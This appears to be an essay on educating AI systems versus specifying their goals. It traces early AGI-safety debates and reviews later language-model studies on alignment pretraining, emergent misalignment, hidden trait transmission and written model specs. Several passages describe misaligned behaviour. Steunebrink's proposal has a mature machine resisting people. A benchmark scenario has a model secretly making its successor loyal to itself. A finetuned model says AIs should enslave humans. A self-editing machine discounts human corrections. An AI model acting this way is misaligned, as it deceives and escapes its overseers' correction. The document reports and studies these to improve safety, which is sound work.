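The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded AI safety research, recommended a grant of $196,650 for the project. According to the institute's *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, IDSIA was to deliver a widely applicable method for controlling the growth of such machines. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, listed the project's output up to October 2016, which included papers, talks, and an unpublished set of requirements for teaching a machine ethical values, but no test results. One EXPAI system, AERA, already existed, and its developers had shown that it could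 learn by observation to take part in a conversation. This is evidence that the design can learn, but not that it would keep to its constraints under pressure.

Steunebrink also disagreed with Wang. In *About Understanding and Values*, a 2016 talk at MIRI's colloquium, he argued that a machine's values must become stable. The machine would be open to new constraints during an early sensitive period, then gradually close itself to them. After that, it should resist even people who gave it tasks that violated its values. In the 2017 slides, he added that this has to happen before the machine can stop someone from pressing its off switch.

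The early lessons matter a great deal, because a machine that settles on a mistaken value will defend it against its teachers. MIRI wanted machines that help people fix such mistakes. EXPAI also depends on parts that designers must get right beforehand, including the controller and the rule that the machine cannot delete its constraints. So at least this version of educating a machine begins with a specification, though a much smaller one than a full account of its goals.

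### Waiting for a machine to study

Wang told Muehlhauser that people who don't know how to build an AGI have no chance of knowing how to make one safe. He expected to learn most of what there is to know about educating machines by interacting with baby AGIs. Muehlhauser replied that most of the open safety problems he had already listed for Wang, such as finding out what people want, did not require a working AGI. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* defends starting early with a precedent from computer security. Researchers successfully studied covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information out of a system, decades before anyone found them in use.

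The argument resumed in late 2014, when Soares announced MIRI's agenda online. One reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced capabilities existed, and thought theory and capabilities had to develop together. The reader had found even a primitive prototype "immensely valuable" for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a generally intelligent prototype would be immensely valuable, but nobody had one and it might be some time before anyone did. He thought it unwise to neglect safety research until then.

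Another objection was that bridge builders and aircraft designers knew the basic laws of physics and still had to experiment. Soares agreed with that too. Experiments help people work out which theoretical questions to ask, and later deal with complications the theory leaves out. But he didn't think the systems of 2014 were close enough to AGI for experiments on them to be much use.

Mark Friedenbach, another participant in the discussion, held a view close to Wang's. He argued that human intelligence is general because it keeps drifting from one way of solving problems to another, so a humanlike intelligence with steadfast goals may be a contradiction in terms. Soares agreed that a general reasoner would have to keep finding new methods, but did not think this ruled out the kind of reliability he wanted. A machine can change its methods without changing its goals, but whether it would do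 so depends on how separate the two are in its design, which is hard to check without a design to examine.

By this point both sides wanted theory as well as experiments. They disagreed about whether people could learn anything about AGI from the machines they could build at the time. Arguments about the limits of proof could not have settled this, because it depended on how the technology would develop.

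### A proof about a model and a guarantee about the world

A proof shows that something follows from certain axioms. When the axioms describe a machine and its surroundings, the proof is about a model of the world. A guarantee that the machine will do no harm in the world would also require the model to be accurate and to include everything that matters, which no proof from the axioms can establish.

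A general machine's safety cannot be guaranteed in advance, because it will meet situations that nobody described beforehand. As Wang pointed out, it can then do harm through ignorance, however good its goals are.

Bieger and colleagues reasoned that if people cannot predict what a machine will do, they cannot guarantee its safety. But people can often prove something about behavior they cannot predict. Nobody knows in advance which moves a strong chess program will make, yet its programmers can prove that all of them will be legal. In the comments on *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, one reader argued that programmers could likewise prove that a machine's utility function, the formal statement of its goals, "will only evolve in specified ways". The reader admitted that this would limit how programmers could write the code. Such a proof would address Wang's worry about changing goals,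 at least for that machine, but the programmers would still have to decide which changes to allow.

In its agenda, MIRI sought a formal understanding of why a machine should behave well and assumed that designers would make mistakes. Muehlhauser had told Wang that friendly AI looked impossible "right now". Neither MIRI nor Muehlhauser was promising a guarantee, so the critique mostly doesn't apply to them. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber called their approach complementary to proof and thought that parts of an EXPAI machine might be suitable for formal verification.

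The value of a proof about a model depends on how much of the danger lies outside the model. For a dish-carrying robot, that may be very little, and its owners can read the axioms to learn what to watch for, such as anything coming down the hall faster than 2 meters per second. For a machine that can invent new technology, nobody knows how to write axioms that would be as useful.

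## How today's language models bear on the dispute

When *Safe Baby AGI* came out in 2015, people could only guess whether the machines they were able to build would teach them anything about the safety of AGI. Developers have since built language models that can discuss right and wrong at length, and they put a lot of work into teaching these models how to behave. Bieger does not seem to have compared his proposal with these models, but they are the closest thing there is to a test of it, because they are broad learners that get most of their values from training.

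Developers start with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. They split a vast amount of text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, so the error is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.22 at 0.8. The training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average error, then repeats the process with more text. This first and largest stage of training is called *pretraining*. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues describe the result as a very powerful "auto-complete" tool in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025).

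A pretrained model will continue harmful text, such as a bomb threat, as fluently as harmless text. In *post-training*, developers teach it to act as an assistant. They train it to predict examples of good conversations. They also have people or another model compare two answers to the same request, then adjust the parameters to make the better answer more likely. Some developers write down principles, have a model use them to criticize and revise answers, and train on the results.

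### An education that starts late

Much of this fits what Bieger and colleagues expected. Language models make mistakes and encounter situations nobody planned for, and researchers study their safety by experimenting on running systems. But the order of teaching is very different. In the 2015 plan, developers decide when a machine that can read also gets internet access. Today's models are first pretrained on a large part of the internet's text and then taught how to behave.

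A language model is a weak beginner only early in pretraining, when nobody is teaching it how to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 550 billion tokens each before post-training. The example conversations that followed came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, and only 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations dealt with safety.

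Pretraining undermines one of Bieger's answers to the treacherous turn, that a baby AGI would know too little about people to charm its keepers. A language model's training data includes many accounts of people deceiving each other, and may also describe the methods people use to test the model. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out detailed discussions of monitoring, which could help a model work out when people are watching its reasoning. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's ignorance to prevent deception, though none of this material gives it a motive to deceive.

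In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) compares post-training to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, and considers the model the worse case because it already knows so much. Aydin and colleagues point out that training models for capability first and values later is a historical accident. Early models could do so little that developers concentrated on making them more capable, and most developers started to worry about values only once the models worked well.

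### What a model reads about AI

One way to test the influence of early teachers is to change the text used to pretrain a model. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI, from science fiction about evil computers to technical papers on deceptive machines. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added made-up articles, stories and lectures, amounting to about 1% of the text. The additions for one version described AIs that behave badly when the stakes are high, and those for the other described AIs that behave well.

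They then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. They had written matching documents for only 2,671 of the scenarios. The table shows how often each version picked the misaligned option, the one at odds with what its developers want.

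| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training. When given a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The extra training text lowered scores on tests of general ability by a few points.

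These are large effects for 1% of the text, and they support Bieger's claim that teachers have a strong influence. They give less support to the idea of sheltering the learner. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and after post-training, even the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.

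The test is simple, however. It measures which option a model predicts an AI assistant will pick, and these models were too weak to carry out most of the plans described. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning on difficult tasks that leading companies now use.

The evidence is less clear on whether the lessons have to come early. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Timing made a larger difference on one test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added short comments to about a tenth of the documents, written in the first person as the future assistant and judging each text against a written set of values. They trained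 one 3-billion-parameter model on these comments from the beginning and another on the same comments only in the final stage of pretraining. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the lessons, the model trained on them early chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them late. The late-trained model was at least as good at resisting *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

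The two teams used different lessons as well as different tests. Most of the documents in the first experiment describe what AIs do, while the comments in the second are in the voice that the assistant will later use. When Minder and colleagues used third-person comments with a smaller model, it followed the written values hardly better than a model with no comments. So an early start may matter only for some kinds of lesson, but two experiments on small models aren't enough to be sure.

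Minder and colleagues also tested how later training affected their finished models' values. After training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the models' values got worse, although the models taught early kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples reversed most of the decline. For these models, Byrnes was right to worry that a machine would lose its early lessons as it kept learning, but a modest amount of review was enough to deal with the problem.

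### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A teacher can also have a strong influence without meaning to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant did not mention. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time.

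The researchers then asked the retrained model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harmfulness. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to the selected questions, but the retrained model did about 20% of the time. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

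Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The assistant wrote identical insecure code whether or not the user had asked for it, but it was helping the user in one case and quietly harming them in the other. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent behind the code affected what the model learned.

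The household robot generalized too little from its training and learned only to ask about notes. GPT-4o, in contrast, generalized very broadly from narrow training. Anyone who checked only the code it wrote would have missed most of what it had learned.

The experiment also bears on Yudkowsky's detached lever objection, that a kind upbringing works on children only because of machinery they are born with. Training on human text may give a model some of that machinery, because predicting what people write requires learning how kind and cruel people talk and act. Minder and colleagues build on the hypothesis that pretraining gives the model a large repertoire of characters and post-training selects one of them to be the assistant. If so, a fairly small number of lessons could produce a kind assistant, because the model would already have learned kind characters in pretraining.

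If lessons can pick out a malicious character in the same way, one would expect emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, which became stronger when the model learned to write insecure code. They also found emergent misalignment in a model that had only had pretraining, so post-training cannot be the sole cause. For language models, then, lessons do seem to act on something inside the model that shapes its character. But nobody designed that mechanism, and a model that plays a kind character in familiar situations may still behave differently in unfamiliar ones. These experiments don't resolve that problem, which was Yudkowsky's deeper worry.

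Good early training, at least in the form tested so far, does not protect a model from later bad training of this kind. Tice and colleagues checked whether training on their documents about well-behaved AIs would prevent emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

The most awkward result for Bieger's plan is that weak models hardly show the harmful effect of narrow training. Betley and colleagues found almost none in the weaker models they tested, against 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1. A team that tested only the weaker models might have concluded that narrow training was safe. Good effects can also be smaller in weak models. Minder and colleagues found a 19-point advantage from an early start, but only about 4 points in their smaller models. Watching a learner while it is weak is still useful, but some of the effects that watchers most need to know about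 may not have appeared yet.

On the other hand, nobody seems to have predicted from theory that training a model on bad code would make it praise Nazis. Researchers found this by experiment and were surprised. In this case, Wang was right when he told Muehlhauser that people would learn how to educate machines mainly by interacting with them.

Testing what a model has learned is also hard. Most studies of emergent misalignment report only the share of bad answers to a short list of questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with the same score can be misaligned in different ways, and proposes measuring eight kinds of behavior separately. A teacher needs to know which of these behaviors to correct.

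### Raising a model from the start

Aydin and colleagues want to replace "model training" with "model raising", in which a model learns values along with everything else. Their proposal is close to Bieger's, though they don't cite him. They would rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". The model would read that "I" am reading *Moby Dick* today, instead of the bare text. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple definitions of honesty would come first, historical cases of corruption later, and hard dilemmas last. They hope a model raised this way would find it difficult to use its skills against its values, because it had learned both together.

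Their paper contains no experiments. Three of its five authors later worked on the study by Minder and colleagues, which tested two of the paper's ideas, the first-person voice and the early start. The study kept the documents in their ordinary order. Its largest model was far smaller than the leading models, and Minder and colleagues say nobody knows whether the results hold at the larger scale.

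People cannot rewrite trillions of words by hand, so Aydin and colleagues would have an existing model do it. They accept that the model's own values may be superficial, but argue that it will behave well as long as no one is trying to subvert it. In a later experiment, reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code. They then had it write sequences of numbers and discarded any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Checking training text for objectionable content may therefore not be enough if the model that wrote it is misaligned.

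In *Formal Raising*, Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump add explicit rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority, and the program counts how many rules an action breaks at each level:

V_Π(a) = the number of rules with priority Π that action *a* breaks

The program counts the rules that each of two actions would break at each priority level, starting with the highest. It chooses the action that breaks fewer rules at the first level where the counts differ. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, which breaks a rule with priority 100. Lying breaks only the rule about truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore chooses the lie, even though nobody wrote an exception for lies that save lives. If the counts are equal at every level, the program reports that its rules do not settle the matter, and a teacher can step in.

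Drechsler and Plump demonstrated this with a small C program and did not train a language model. The program never has to determine whether an action endangers a life, because someone has already supplied the answer. Making that judgment is the hard part, and the difficulty is much like the one Bostrom saw in defining happiness for a computer. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of a large language model with current methods, and suggest checking particular points instead, such as the model's use of tools.

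Drechsler and Plump's follow-up, *Secure Formal Raising*, applies the method to the classroom. They proved that a simplified model has six security properties, for example that only a confirmed teacher can change the rules. A computer then checked more than 72 million possible steps and found no violations. But the check also found 21,708 cases in which the system allowed a student to use a tool or export data although nobody had confirmed where the instruction came from, so a malicious web page could have supplied it. The proofs were correct, but none of the six properties covered this case. Drechsler and Plump added a requirement to close the gap, which they discovered only by running the system and examining the results.

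Minai also wants machines to learn values in stages, from the beginning, but expects less from it. The goal is "bounded alignment", in which a machine's behavior is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Even deeply rooted values may fail under stress or bad influences, as they do in people. This standard is less reassuring for a machine that makes many decisions or can do a lot of damage. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, 99.99% of them acceptable, still makes one unacceptable decision every day. People tolerate such lapses in each other partly because one person can usually do only limited damage.

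Minai would also build in traits that make a machine easier to teach, which brings the proposal closer to Yudkowsky and Byrnes than to relying on upbringing alone. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe what could go wrong without such traits. (The first author is Charles Wang, not Bieger's coauthor Pei Wang.) They imagine a machine that learns both from success at its tasks and from human correction, and can edit the way it learns. Corrections tend to interfere with its tasks, so it gradually gives them less weight. If each edit halves the weight, then after ten edits a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The machine may still pass every familiar test. Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing how far a fixed set of corrections changes a machine, as well as how it behaves. Developers following Bieger's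 plan would need something like this test, because the plan depends on being able to keep teaching the machine.

### Written principles as lessons

Specification is still used, but in a form that neither side described in 2015. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". "Formal" here means official. The Model Spec consists of ordinary prose with examples and does not mathematically define what a model should value.

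OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Under the new version's five values, models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

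The revision also instructs models to cooperate when people monitor, correct or shut them down, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). This instruction describes the behavior sought in the third challenge on MIRI's 2014 agenda, an agent that helps its programmers fix it. But MIRI wanted to know what kind of design would make an agent follow such an instruction even when it could do otherwise, and the instruction doesn't provide one.

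Still, it is remarkable that plain-language instructions help at all. Bostrom feared that a machine might grasp concepts like "justice" only once it was too powerful to correct. Language models learned to use such words well while their developers could still retrain them. That makes the timing problem less severe than it looked in 2014, and it lets teachers explain a value instead of only rewarding the behavior. It does not solve the problem Soares raised, that a machine can understand what people want without being motivated to do it.

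The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, and that the company is looking for training methods that would help them adopt the document's principles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the document is a good enough textbook. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict.
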